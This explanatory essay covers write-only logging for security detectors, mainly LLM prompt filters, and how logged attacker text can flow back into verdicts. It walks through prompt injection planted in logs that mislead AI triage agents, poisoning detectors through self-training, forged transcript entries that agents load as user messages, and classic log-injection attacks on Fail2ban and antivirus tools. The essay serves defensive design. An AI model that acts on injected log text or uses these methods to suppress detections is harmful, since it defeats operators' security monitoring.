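# Write-only logging in AI security pipelines: whether a detector should read its own logs

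## What a detector, a log and a read-back path are

In a security system with write-only logging, the component that screens incoming material can add entries to the system's log but cannot read them. The restriction matters because outsiders write much of what a security log contains. A filter in front of a chatbot records the prompts it blocks, and a firewall in front of a website records the requests it blocks. If those records later affect what the filter or firewall does, attackers gain some influence over it. The drawback of the restriction is that the component cannot learn from the log's examples of real attacks, which are an obvious source of useful information.

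### From input to log entry

A *detector* screens each input, which may be a prompt, a web request, a file, or an event such as a login attempt, and labels it as an attack or as harmless. The system acts on this label, called the verdict, and writes the input, the verdict and some context to a *log*.

Verdict and action are separate because an operator can attach different actions to the same verdict. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells a filter for language models called Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a customer can set it either to block harmful content or to mask it by replacing it with an identifier. AWS's firewall for websites has more options. *Log fields for protection pack (web ACL) traffic* lists allow, block, CAPTCHA (a puzzle for telling people from programs) and a further challenge.

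AWS publishes a sample firewall log entry for a web request that carries a SQL injection, a fragment of database query language that the attacker hopes the website will pass to its database. The fragment is in a header, one of the labelled lines that a browser sends along with the address it is requesting. The request matches a firewall rule for SQL injection, and the firewall blocks it. The log entry contains the name of the rule, the action, the part of the request where the match occurred and the matched fragment, cut into three pieces. It also contains a copy of the request with all its headers.

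A hostile prompt takes a similar route. Suppose a company runs a chatbot on AWS with a guardrail switched on, and someone types a prompt to get an answer that the model should refuse. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that the guardrail checks the input against all of the customer's policies in parallel. If it intervenes, the user gets a prepared message and the system discards the model's run. Otherwise the model answers, and the guardrail checks the answer too. The documentation of Sumo Logic, which sells log-analysis software, includes a sample log entry for a model call. The entry contains the time, account, caller's identity, region, request number and model name, followed by the body of the input.

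| Who chose the content | Web request | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The sender | Headers, path, query string, method | The text of the prompt |
| The system, or the company running it | Rule name, action, request number | Time, account, region, request number, model name, length and temperature settings |
| The system made the field, the sender filled it | The matched fragment | A separate field for blocked prompts, in products that have one |

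The bottom row is the easiest to misjudge because the firewall creates the field for matched text and files it beside the rule name, but the attacker wrote the text. Some other fields can be unreliable too. The User-Agent header is the browser's description of itself, and a sender can put anything there. According to Debian's copy of the manual for Apache, a widely used web server, the logged network address may belong to a proxy between the user and the server. The manual also advises administrators not to trust the logged username when the server has answered with status code 401, because the visitor has not yet proved who they are.

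Blocking an attack stops the request from reaching the website, or the prompt from getting an answer, but the attack's text can still be logged because the block is the event that the log exists to record. AWS's *Create your guardrail* states that everything a guardrail blocks will appear as plain text in the logs of model calls, if the customer has enabled those logs. Kong's *Log blocked request and response content*, documentation for a gateway that sits between applications and models, describes an option that makes the gateway copy the original prompt into a separate field when it blocks a request.

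AWS recommends using the recorded patterns to investigate false alarms from its SQL injection rules, and an analyst can hardly judge whether a rule misfired without seeing the text that triggered it. But keeping that text gives attackers a reliable way to put their own words in the log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes an attacker with no credentials, no access to the internal network and no power to alter stored entries. This attacker can still write to the log at no cost by sending traffic to any public service, and blocked requests have misled AI agents that later read them.

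The hazard is older than language models. Red Hat's *CVE-2001-1556*, a record of a vulnerability in Apache, describes how attackers could put control characters into the log to hide requests or fake their source addresses when an administrator viewed the file with ordinary Unix tools. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) describes a related trick in which line-break characters split one entry into two, so that the second is fake. Cleaning the input before writing it to the log prevents both attacks, but it doesn't stop a well-formed sentence whose meaning is harmful.

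### The four forms of read-back

A *read-back path* is any route by which logged content can influence a later verdict or action. There are four forms:

- **A rule or tool parses the log and acts.** A query searches the log for prompts that a guardrail blocked with high confidence, and raises an alert.
- **The operator retrains the detector on the log.** A prompt classifier learns each week from the prompts of the week before.
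- **The system compares new inputs with stored ones.** A prompt that closely resembles a recorded attack gets a refusal.
- **A language model reads the log.** An assistant goes through the night's alerts and tells an analyst which ones to look at.

The effect of an attacker's text depends on how the detector uses its log. If a parsing rule reads the log, the text has to match a pattern or avoid one. If the detector is retrained on the log, the text is one example among many and works by shifting what the detector learns. If the detector compares new inputs with stored entries, a single entry can become the standard for judging everything that resembles it. If a language model reads the log, it may take the text as an instruction, in which case one entry can be enough, without any retraining.

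A read-back path can exist even where nothing reads the attacker's words. The query in the first example comes from Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*, a detection rule for AWS guardrail logs. Its conditions include the action, the policy name and the confidence level, all of which the system wrote. An outsider can still produce such entries at will by sending prompts that the guardrail is sure to block.

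People can also create a read-back path. If an auditor reads the log and then rewrites a filter rule, the logged content influences later verdicts. Designers of write-only logs allow this deliberately because they assume a person working apart from the detector is harder to steer than an automatic process, though attackers can steer people too by forging log entries.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoning

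*Prompt injection* is text in the data given to a language model that the model follows as an instruction. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace it to joining untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The model receives both as one text and has to work out which parts are instructions. In direct injection the user types the injected text, while in indirect injection an attacker plants it in something the model will consult later, such as a web page or a log. Pandey and Bhujang treat the log as a special case, since an attacker who uses a web page must wait for someone to retrieve it, while a log collects hostile traffic by design. One request can carry both the intrusion and the text meant to excuse it, and the attacker needs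 to know only that a language model is used somewhere downstream, not how its prompt is worded.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a direct attack, meaning one carried out by the system's own user. A jailbreak overrides the developer's limits on what the model may produce, whereas an injection replaces the instructions of whoever set the model its task. The two overlap in practice, and AWS's guardrail looks for both under one category, prompt attacks. Once logged, however, they pose different risks. A recorded jailbreak aimed at a chatbot may have no effect on a different model that sorts alerts, but it is valuable training material for a detector, so an attacker has reason to corrupt it.

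*Poisoning* means placing content in data that a detector learns from, so that its later verdicts change. The verdicts change only when the operator retrains the detector or adds the content to a store of examples, which may be long after the attacker has left. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several kinds of poisoning by their aim, including targeted poisoning, which changes the verdict on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning, which teaches the model to behave as the attacker wants whenever a particular pattern appears. They also describe a constraint that fits logs well, the "label limit", under which the attacker supplies the examples but not the labels. This constraint is weak under *self-training*, where an operator retrains a detector on past inputs labeled with the detector's own verdicts. The attacker has to find text that the current detector already labels usefully, and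 can do so by sending inputs and watching which ones get through. Pandey and Bhujang use "poisoning" more loosely in their title, since the attacks they test are prompt injections and leave the model unchanged.

### Two kinds of error

A detector can go wrong in two directions. A *false positive* is a harmless input that it flags, and a *false negative* is an attack that it misses. Suppose a detector screens 10,000 prompts in a day, of which 100 are attacks:

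| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The *false negative rate* is the share of attacks that it misses, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Because attacks are rare, slightly more than half of the flagged prompts (99 of 189) are harmless, even with a false positive rate of 1%. Retraining this detector on its own log would teach it that those 99 prompts were attacks and that the 10 attacks it missed were harmless.

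An attacker who causes a false negative gets an attack through. The nearest term in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is an integrity violation, in which a system works against its purpose and produces the output the attacker wants. The violation may be hard to see in the detector's statistics. If poisoning lets through one particular attack that the detector used to catch, the false negative rate in the example rises from 10% to 11%, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

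False positives hurt people with legitimate requests. If an attacker pushes the false positive rate up to 10%, the detector refuses 990 harmless prompts a day. Vassilev and colleagues call such a loss of access an availability breakdown. The attacker also benefits because the 90 real attacks are now mixed into 1,080 flags, so whoever does the *triage* (deciding which alerts a human analyst sees and which are closed) has to find one real attack in every twelve flags.

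*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster from the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists what an attacker can get from AI agents in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's alerts. The attacker can suppress detections, which produces false negatives, or trigger decoy investigations, which have much the same effect as false positives. The attacker can also keep the agent from reaching a conclusion, which Seymour calls denial of analysis, or direct its tool calls. False-positive and false-negative rates don't measure attacker-directed tool calls, which can be worse than a wrong verdict when the agent reading the log can act as well as label.

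### Write-only, append-only and tamper-evident

A *write-only* log is one that the detection system can add entries to but cannot read, while separate auditors still can. Permissions can enforce this. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* gives a policy for the role that delivers model logs, which allows the role to create a log stream and put events into it but includes no action for reading.

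An *append-only* log is one whose entries nobody can change or delete. Anyone, including the detector, may still be able to read it.

A *tamper-evident* log makes changes visible, though it need not prevent them. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes the usual construction, a Merkle tree. The system computes a hash of every record, a short value that changes if the record changes. It then hashes those values in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single value remains, the tree head. Altering any record changes every hash above it, including the head, so an auditor who kept the earlier head will notice. The design in Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* relies on such auditors. It assumes that the machine keeping the log may falsify it, and requires the machine to prove on demand that a given entry is still present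 and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions.

The term "write-only" is not used consistently. In their conference slides, Crosby and Wallach list "write only" hardware appliances among the commercial products for tamper evidence. There the phrase presumably refers to protecting old entries, not to keeping a detector from reading them.

Append-only storage or a tamper-evident log hinders an attacker who has broken into a server and wants to erase the traces. A write-only rule for the detector doesn't stop that attacker. It addresses a different threat, from someone who only sends requests and hopes that the stored text will influence a later verdict. This attacker doesn't need to alter any entry. If the detector learns from the log, the poisoning still works even though the append-only log preserves the text and a Merkle tree proves that it is exactly what the system recorded.

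## A prompt filter that can write its log but not read it

No vendor of prompt filters appears to document a log that its own filter cannot read, so the following design is a constructed example. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) describes the closest published design, a scheme for AI agents that operate computer systems. Its main ledger holds only typed records of what changed, each checked against a schema. Free text, such as web headers and error messages, goes into a separate store. An agent can still fetch that text, wrapped in markers that label it as untrusted, but by the paper's own account the markers then offer no formal guarantee. More commonly, the log is append-only but readable, as in the Laravel AI Guardrails package (*Append-only audit*).

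### The design and its formal property

Suppose a company runs a chatbot, and its detector is a filter that screens each prompt before it reaches the model. The filter's behaviour depends on a release, which consists of the classifier's weights, a list of rules and the score above which the filter blocks. The filter can read the release but not change it. It scores each prompt and returns "block" or "pass". It then sends a log entry with the time, request number, release number, score, verdict and full prompt, and clears its working memory.

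Auditors in another department read the log. If they find that the filter misses some kind of attack, they propose a new release, and a second person tests it on a fixed set of prompts before approving it. Until then the filter runs unchanged, however many attacks it has logged.

Let x be the current prompt, θ everything in the release, and f the filter's procedure. The verdict is

f(x; θ).

In a system with a read-back path, the verdict is

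f(x; θ, g(L)),

where L is the log and g is whatever the system computes from it, such as a count, a summary or the most similar stored attack.

The same prompt x could arrive after an attacker has sent nothing or after the attacker has sent a million prompts. Without read-back, the filter runs the same procedure on the same x and θ in both cases, so it returns the same verdict. No earlier request can change a later verdict. (If the filter uses random numbers, the probability of each verdict stays the same, provided that every request gets fresh ones.) With read-back, the verdicts can differ if the attacker's entries change g(L) and f responds to the change.

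If the filter screens whole conversations, x includes earlier messages in the same conversation, so they can affect the verdict, but other people's conversations cannot. The argument also assumes that f finishes. An attacker who floods the machine until the filter times out has influenced later requests in a way that the formula leaves out.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports a test that illustrates the difference between storing text and reading it. A language model answered from log entries that a search step had retrieved, and some entries contained injected instructions. In two set-ups, one with 100 entries and one with 50, the search never retrieved the poisoned entry and the attack never succeeded. The newsletter warns that this doesn't show the model resisted the attack, since it may not have seen the text. The outcome in that system depended on what the search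 returned, whereas a write-only log never returns anything to the filter.

### Two older theories of integrity

The principle that a trusted process should not read less trusted data comes from Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force that dealt with sabotage of military data. Biba defined "observation" as testing information in a way that affects which state the observing process enters. This is close to the definition of a read-back path, and it includes cases where the text is never displayed or copied.

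Biba's strict integrity policy gives every process and every piece of data an integrity level. A process may read only data at its own level or above, and may change data or call other processes only at its own level or below. Biba proved that under these rules information cannot travel from a lower level to a higher one, even through a chain of intermediaries. The proof therefore covers a helper program that reads the log and passes a summary to the filter.

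Applied naively, the policy would make the filter useless, because a highly trusted filter could not read an untrusted prompt. Biba's levels have a second component that helps here. Besides a class, such as high or low, each level has a set of compartments, and one level is at or above another only if its class is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. Biba meant compartments for areas of work such as logistics or budget control, but a designer could give each request its own. The filter process handling request 7 would then have a low class and the single compartment "7":

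| | Class | Compartments | Can the filter read it? | Can the filter change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release, θ | High | All | Yes | No |
| Prompt 7 | Low | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| The log | Low | None | No | Yes |

The log has no compartments because it mixes text from many senders. With these labels, Biba's rules give exactly the write-only design, and the proof shows that neither the log nor another request can influence the verdict on prompt 7.

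MITRE acknowledged that the strict policy denies a process access to a lot of data. The report also described looser policies. Under the low-water-mark policy, a process may read anything, but its level then drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and only a restart restores it. Under the ring policy, a process may read anything and keep its level, but its programmers are responsible for checking what it reads. A detector that learns from its log is much like a process under the ring policy.

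David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) started from business practices such as bookkeeping. One of their rules requires every approved procedure to write enough information to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct the operation later. Another concerns unconstrained data, which comes from outside the system's control. Someone must certify that any procedure accepting such data will, for every possible input, either turn it into valid data or reject it.

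Clark and Wilson's rules allow a detector to read its log only if it has been certified to behave correctly on every possible input. Certification is feasible for a program that reads only the verdict column and rejects anything except "block" and "pass". Nobody knows how to certify a language model that reads the prompts themselves.

### Enforcing the restriction

The most direct method is a credential that only permits adding entries, like the AWS role for delivering model logs. On a single Linux machine, this takes more than one setting. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how operating systems protect logs with an append-only file attribute and strict permissions, while most AI agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. To make the log write-only, the administrator must also deny the filter read permission and assign the file to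 a different account, because a file's owner can restore its own permissions.

Encryption protects log entries that are exposed by mistake. The filter encrypts each entry with a public key, and only the auditors hold the private key that decrypts it. If a configuration error later gives the filter access to the stored log, it still can't read the entries. This works only if the filter discards the original text and doesn't leave a copy elsewhere, such as in a crash report. Anyone with the public key can encrypt an entry, so the filter should also sign its entries to prove that it wrote them.

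A one-way network link, or data diode, has a transmitter at the filter's end and only a receiver at the log's end, so nothing can come back, not even confirmation that an entry arrived. Biba's report includes a provision that a process calling on another should generally not learn whether the call succeeded. If the filter learns that a write has failed and blocks all prompts until logging resumes, an attacker can change later verdicts by filling the disk, even though the filter never reads an entry. Entries can get lost on a one-way link, but auditors can spot the gaps if the filter numbers the entries.

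All of these controls fail if the people who run the filter can switch them off, so the log belongs in a separate account with different administrators. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends similar independence for AI agents that audit other agents, including separately governed signing keys, a separate route for capturing events, and regular human checks of the underlying records. Without this independence, a compromised auditor could sign and file a false finding that looks valid. The paper also says that auditing the auditor may only move the problem up a level. An AI auditor is especially awkward for a write-only log because it reads everything the filter is forbidden to read. If its findings update the filter automatically, they reopen the path from the log back to the filter.

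### Read-back paths that survive by accident

Even with all these controls in place, log data can still reach the filter, usually through a component that nobody thinks of as part of the detector.

Caches are easy to miss because they may hold no readable text. AppSec Santa's *Prompt Inspector*, a review of a commercial filter, describes a first stage that stores hashes of malicious inputs and immediately blocks any input with the same hash. The cache makes the filter faster, but it also preserves old verdicts. If one release wrongly flags a harmless prompt and the next release corrects the mistake, the filter will keep blocking the prompt until someone clears the cache. *llm-fw*, an open-source filter, has a similar feature that allows prompts instead of blocking them. An operator can mark a blocked prompt as a false positive with one click, and the filter will never block an identical prompt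 again, even if an attacker fooled the operator into approving it.

Alert thresholds can depend on the log too. Suppose a system normally blocks 100 prompts a day and raises an alert when a day's total exceeds twice the average of the previous seven days. An attacker brings the total up to 190 a day for a week, just below the limit of 200, which raises the average to 190 and the limit to 380. After a second week at 370 a day, the limit is 740. The system then raises no alert at volumes that would have triggered one two weeks earlier.

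Debugging assistants need to read logs to do their job. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) presents Sieve, which gives a language model a sample of log lines and has it write code to answer an analyst's question. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could craft lines that influence the model if sampled. Sieve's prompt tells the model to treat the lines only as examples of the log's format, and the paper suggests further precautions for untrusted logs, such as human review of the generated code. It also notes that the analyst could already read the same lines. That is a fair response to concerns about leaked data, but it doesn't address the risk that the analyst changes a filter rule because of a wrong answer from the assistant.

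Logged text can stop an AI agent from doing its work even if no model obeys it. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* describes a visitor who added an extra parameter to a web address. The website ignored the parameter, but the server logged the address. When an AI agent later searched the logs, its safety filter flagged the text as an attempted injection, and the session ended in a refusal. The author considers this a false positive rather than an attack, which seems right.

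Agents may also keep a record of their own activity and reload it later. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents that write transcripts to files their own tools can modify. When the researchers placed a forged record in a transcript and resumed the session, all three agents loaded it as a message from the user. Screening text before storing it would not solve this. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), the poisoned memories are ordinary false statements, such as a wrong number of music playlists. They contain no instructions or disguised code, so a scanner that checks only the text cannot detect that the number is wrong.

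Scheduled training jobs can undermine the design without changing the filter's permissions. A job set up years ago may have its own credential for the log storage and use the log to train new weights every Sunday. The filter still never reads the log L, but its weights θ now depend on it, and no one has reviewed the change.

A simple test can reveal some of these paths. The team sends a fixed set of prompts, then a large volume of varied traffic, then the fixed set again, all under the same release. If the filter isn't random and any verdict has changed, some path is feeding information from earlier traffic back into the filter. Unchanged verdicts are weaker evidence that no such path exists, because the varied traffic may not include the input that triggers it.

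### The cost of having no memory

A filter without memory treats an attacker's hundredth attempt exactly like the first. Suppose each attempt gets through with probability 1% and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts and a 90% chance after 230. A program can send that many prompts in minutes.

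The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. A fixed, non-random filter gives the same verdict to an exact repeat, so the attacker has to vary the prompt. If the filter catches all the variants for the same reason, 100 attempts may be hardly more likely to succeed than one. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can have a better than 63% chance. The operator can't tell from the 1% figure alone which case applies.

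The auditors will find the whole series of attempts in the log, but possibly only after one has worked. They can respond only by releasing a new version of the filter, and until they do, the current version loses accuracy as attacks change.

The usual reply is to give the filter a small memory that contains no text. The filter counts each account's recent blocked prompts and stops accepting prompts from an account when its count gets too high. Rate limiters are already common in this area. *Self-learning prompt injection detection engine for LLM applications*, a Python package, includes one that works per user, session or customer organisation over a sliding time window.

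Such a counter is technically a read-back path, because earlier requests now affect later verdicts. But a designer can limit the effect. Let n be the number of prompts from an account that the filter has blocked today, and suppose the system refuses a prompt if f(x; θ) returns "block" or if n has reached 5. The counter can then only add refusals, so an attacker can't use it to get through a prompt that the release would have blocked. The attacker can't put an instruction in it either, since the system needs to distinguish only six values, from 0 to 5.

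This guarantee disappears if accounts with good records get lighter screening. An attacker could then send harmless prompts for a month to build trust, and use that trust for one attack.

With the limit of five, an attacker with one account has a 4.9% chance of success in a day, compared with 63% for 100 attempts without a counter. The attacker can get back to 100 attempts, and a 63% chance, by using 20 accounts or by using one account for 20 days. How much the counter helps therefore depends on how hard it is to get accounts. It helps a bank, which knows its customers, much more than a free chatbot that asks only for an email address.

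Attackers can also turn the counter against other people. If it counts by customer organisation, one hostile employee can lock out a whole company. Counting by user doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can plant an injection in a web page that other people's assistants will read. Each time the filter blocks the page's text, an innocent user's count goes up. The system could count only what users type, but then it would miss repeated attempts through web pages. Storage is another weakness, because the Python package's limiter is advertised as having bounded memory and so needs a policy for when that memory is full. If it discards the oldest counts, an attacker with enough accounts may be able to push out a count and start again from zero.

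For most services, the counter seems worth using. It gives up the strict property but creates a real obstacle to low-effort probing, and the worst an attacker can do with it is cause refusals. Refusals are still a serious harm where people depend on the service, so those people need a quick way to get an account unlocked.

### Log4Shell: an attack during writing

The formal property assumes that writing an entry only adds it to the log. Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, violated that assumption. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which devoted its first review to the case, said developers had built Log4j into millions of systems. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the vulnerability, which became known as Log4Shell, to the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November 2021, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure*.

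Log4j searched the text it was asked to log for specially marked expressions and replaced them with the results of a lookup, so that programmers could add details such as a version number. Sophos' *8 months on, US says Log4Shell will be around for a decade* explains how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker sent text containing an expression that named a server the attacker controlled. When the application logged the text, Log4j interpreted the expression, found the server through a Java directory service, and connected to it. The server could then supply a program for the application's machine to download and run.

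All this happened before the entry reached storage and without anyone reading the log, so a write-only credential would not have prevented it. If the prompt filter used a vulnerable version of Log4j, an attacker could take over the filter's process with one prompt, even one the filter had correctly blocked, and could then replace f.

Some of the enforcement methods would have helped, depending on how the company set them up. If the filter had encrypted each entry before passing it to Log4j, the library would have found no expression to interpret. Blocking the filter's machine from opening connections to the internet would have prevented it from downloading the attacker's program. Neither measure would have protected an auditor whose software decrypted the entry and passed the text to another copy of Log4j. The review board called the vulnerability "endemic" and expected unpatched copies to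 remain in use for a decade or longer.

The case is also a reason not to make the logging code do more. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends making the audit log's pipeline a multi-stage filter that scans prompts and retrieved documents for suspicious patterns, checks the format of tool outputs, and compares documents with known hashes. Most of these checks need only the current input, so they work with a write-only log. The hash comparison also works if a reviewed release supplies the hashes, but not if the pipeline collects them from earlier traffic. But each check adds code that handles an attacker's text on its way into the log. It is safer to run the checks in the filter, with as few privileges as possible, and have the logging code store the result as plain bytes without interpreting it.

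## Fail2ban and antivirus scanners: tools that act on log text

Log4Shell took effect while a program was writing its log. Other attacks target programs that read logs and act on what they find, and these attacks can succeed without a language model. Some of these programs ban network addresses after repeated failed logins, and security researchers were publishing attacks on them by 2007, long before Log4Shell. Others are antivirus scanners, which check logs as they would any other file on the disk, and researchers presented attacks on them in 2023.

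### From failed login to firewall rule

A server that accepts remote logins from the internet gets a steady stream of password guesses. Fail2ban, DenyHosts and BlockHosts are open-source programs that ban the addresses the guesses come from. GitHub Security Lab, which audited version 0.11.2 of Fail2ban in 2021, traced how it does this:

1. A visitor enters a wrong username or password in OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins. OpenSSH writes a line to the system log that includes the username and the visitor's network address.
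2. Fail2ban notices that the log file has changed and compares the new line with a list of patterns for known error messages.
3. If a pattern matches, Fail2ban takes the address from the place where the pattern expects it and adds one to that address's count of failures.
4. When the count reaches a limit, Fail2ban adds a firewall rule that blocks the address for a time.

DenyHosts and BlockHosts work similarly, but they add the address to a file of hosts that the server refuses. In the notation used for the prompt filter, g(L) is the set of addresses with too many recorded failures.

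GitHub Security Lab considered this a fairly safe design because Fail2ban has no direct connection to the internet, so a remote attacker can reach it only through the log. But the log includes whatever the attacker typed as a username, and Fail2ban runs with full administrator rights.

### Banning an address of the attacker's choice

The attacker chooses the username, which sits in the middle of a line of plain text with nothing that reliably marks where it ends. *DenyHosts* (January 2007), a security advisory from the Linux distribution Gentoo, credits Tavis Ormandy with finding that an outsider could make the DenyHosts program ban any address by trying to log in with a specially written username. Gentoo told its users to upgrade to version 2.6.

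Five months later, Daniel Cid, who wrote a competing log-analysis tool, showed in *Log injection* (2007) that DenyHosts 2.6 had a similar flaw involving a different field. OpenSSH expects a connecting program to begin by naming its protocol version. If the program sends something else, OpenSSH logs that text, followed by the sender's real address. Cid sent text worded like one of OpenSSH's own login errors, with someone else's address in it. The DenyHosts pattern for that error accepted the wording anywhere in a line, so DenyHosts counted a failure against the address in Cid's text. After five repeats, the default limit, it banned that address. Cid also replaced the address with a wildcard, which made the server refuse remote logins from everyone.

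Fail2ban 0.8 and BlockHosts 2.0.3 had the same weakness. An attacker could also fool BlockHosts through the username in an FTP (file transfer) login, making it ban a false address instead of the attacker's. One log line could therefore lock out an innocent person and leave the attacker free to keep guessing passwords.

### Stricter patterns

Cid's fix for DenyHosts added one character to the pattern, requiring the line to end where the error message ends. OpenSSH always writes the real address after the text it quotes, so a forged message can never come last. The Fail2ban and BlockHosts developers released patches, but DenyHosts had no official patch when Cid published. In February 2008, a user reported to Arch Linux that its DenyHosts package was still vulnerable (Borromini, 2008, *FS#9422*).

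Fail2ban's *Developing Filters*, a guide to writing new patterns, generalizes the repair. A pattern should match the whole line if possible, and should locate the address by text that the application wrote, not text that a user supplied. The guide also recommends that filter writers attack their own patterns by entering an address as the username, and keep the resulting log line as a permanent test.

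A pattern can also be too strict. joel (2007), in *Incorrect patch for fail2ban log injection vulnerability*, reported that a patched pattern no longer matched ordinary failed logins. It expected the line to end right after the address, but OpenSSH adds a port number, so the patch that stopped the forgery also made the detector miss real attacks. Fail2ban's guide gives a similar example, in which a pattern assumes a command contains no spaces, so an attacker who includes a space never gets banned.

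The same kind of flaw kept returning because every application words its log differently and needs its own patterns:

- LWN's *fail2ban* (2009) records a flaw in a filter for an FTP server. The attacker hid an address in a computer's registered internet name, which the server looked up and logged.
- CXSecurity's *Fail2ban 0.8.9, Denial of Service (Apache rules only)* (2013) describes one in the filters for Apache, where a web request could carry the false address.
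- CERT Coordination Center's *Fail2ban postfix and cyrus-imap filters contain denial-of-service vulnerabilities* (2014) describes one in two mail filters, which attackers could exploit with a specially written email address.

The repair seems to have lasted, at least for OpenSSH. When GitHub Security Lab put a false address in a username in 2021, Fail2ban treated the whole string as the username and found the real address. By then, all of Fail2ban's OpenSSH patterns matched the whole line, and the auditor concluded that a remote attacker using only OpenSSH could not exploit them.

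Some logs are too ambiguous for any pattern to parse reliably. Fail2ban's guide describes an application that writes the same message in two situations, with an address in one and a username in the other. If someone chooses a username that looks like an address, the two lines have the same form. Only the application's developers can fix this, by changing what it logs.

### Separate fields and what they leave open

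Ormandy (2007), replying to Cid on the Full Disclosure mailing list, called the whole approach "fundamentally flawed". Ordinary users can usually write anything to a machine's system log, so they can produce a line that matches any pattern. Ormandy recommended btmp for anyone who insisted on reading failed logins back. In this file, Linux stores each failed login as a record with separate fields for the username and the host. An attacker can still type an address as a username, but it stays in the username field.

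Cid agreed this was a good solution, but pointed out that it works only on the machine where the login happened. Ordinary system logs can go to a central server that monitors many machines. Today a central log can also have separate fields, for example in JSON, a common format for structured data. The program that writes the log must escape quotation marks and line breaks in user-supplied text so that the text can't end one field and start another.

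A program that reads logs should still check what each field contains. GitHub Security Lab deliberately gave Fail2ban a loose custom pattern that accepted any text as an address. Fail2ban's own address check was weak, and the auditor was able to insert extra options into the firewall command, which runs with administrator rights. The auditor found no way to use this to take control of the machine, and the standard patterns would have rejected the text. The result is still a good reason to validate an address again just before using it.

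Separate log fields don't stop Fail2ban from banning innocent users when the log entries are true. If everyone in an office reaches the server through one shared public address, one person who enters enough wrong passwords can get the whole office banned, even though OpenSSH logged the failures and Fail2ban read them correctly. The prompt filter's counter likewise lets one person lock out a whole organisation.

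A log field can also accurately record what arrived and still misidentify the sender. Cid noted that some network protocols don't require the two sides to exchange messages before data is accepted. With these protocols, an attacker can put a false source address on a packet, and a system that blocks attackers automatically will block that address. Cid conceded that every form of automated response carries serious risks.

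For password guessing, the operator may not need to take those risks. Ormandy suggested ignoring failed attempts and making sure that users choose strong passwords. GitHub Security Lab advised turning off password logins and using cryptographic keys, which nobody can feasibly guess, before considering Fail2ban. With either measure in place, reading the log adds little protection, because the attacks it would stop have almost no chance of working.

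### Making antivirus software delete a log

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products monitor individual computers and servers and can remove files they flag as malicious. Many of them look for byte signatures, short sequences of bytes taken from known malware. Bar and Cohen, two researchers at the security company SafeBreach, asked whether an outsider could plant such a sequence in a harmless file and get the product to delete it. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* (2023), first presented at the Black Hat USA conference, they started with Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, and reduced a malicious file to 15 characters that still triggered it.

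They got the characters onto a server by sending a web request with the signature in the User-Agent header. Microsoft's web server logged the header, and Defender deleted the log. The attack required no password or malware, since the 15 characters do nothing by themselves. Deleting the log would also remove evidence of anything else the attacker had done on the site.

The attack also worked against databases, including MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and MongoDB. If a website stores its users' names in a database, an attacker can register with the signature as a name, and Defender may then delete the entire database. *EDR = Erase Data Remotely* (Bar and Cohen, 2024), a later conference presentation, showed that failed file-sharing logins with the signature as the username caused Defender to delete the Windows security log. It also showed that a local user without administrator rights could get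 Defender to delete its record of past detections.

The other products differed widely:

| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | Deleted logs and databases on Windows |
| Kaspersky's EDR product for Linux | Deleted logs and databases on Linux, triggered by the same signature |
| Avast and AVG | Scanned only files with certain extensions, which limited the attack |
| Trend Micro | Reacted only if the signature was at the very start of the file |
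| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Cortex XDR, SentinelOne | Not vulnerable to this method |

Bar and Cohen attributed the last result to these products' use of machine learning instead of byte signatures. The result doesn't show that learned detectors are safe from planted text in general, because the researchers chose their text to trigger signatures, and a detector that doesn't use signatures may react to other text.

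### Two patches and two bypasses

Bar and Cohen reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2023, and Microsoft released a patch in April. The patch protected Windows' event logs and most of the databases, but the attack still worked on plain-text web server logs. The researchers also found that it worked on MySQL databases that used an older storage format.

Microsoft released a second patch in December. It rated the flaw "Important", and a copy of the advisory kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists no known exploitation but rates future exploitation as "more likely". According to Bar and Cohen's slides, the patch made Defender exempt files with two features of the older MySQL format. The researchers bypassed it by storing a longer record that did not fit the exemption, so Defender deleted the database again.

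They then gave a known malicious script the same two features, and Defender stopped detecting it. The exemption Microsoft had added to prevent a false positive caused a false negative, which was arguably worse because an attacker could now hide real malware.

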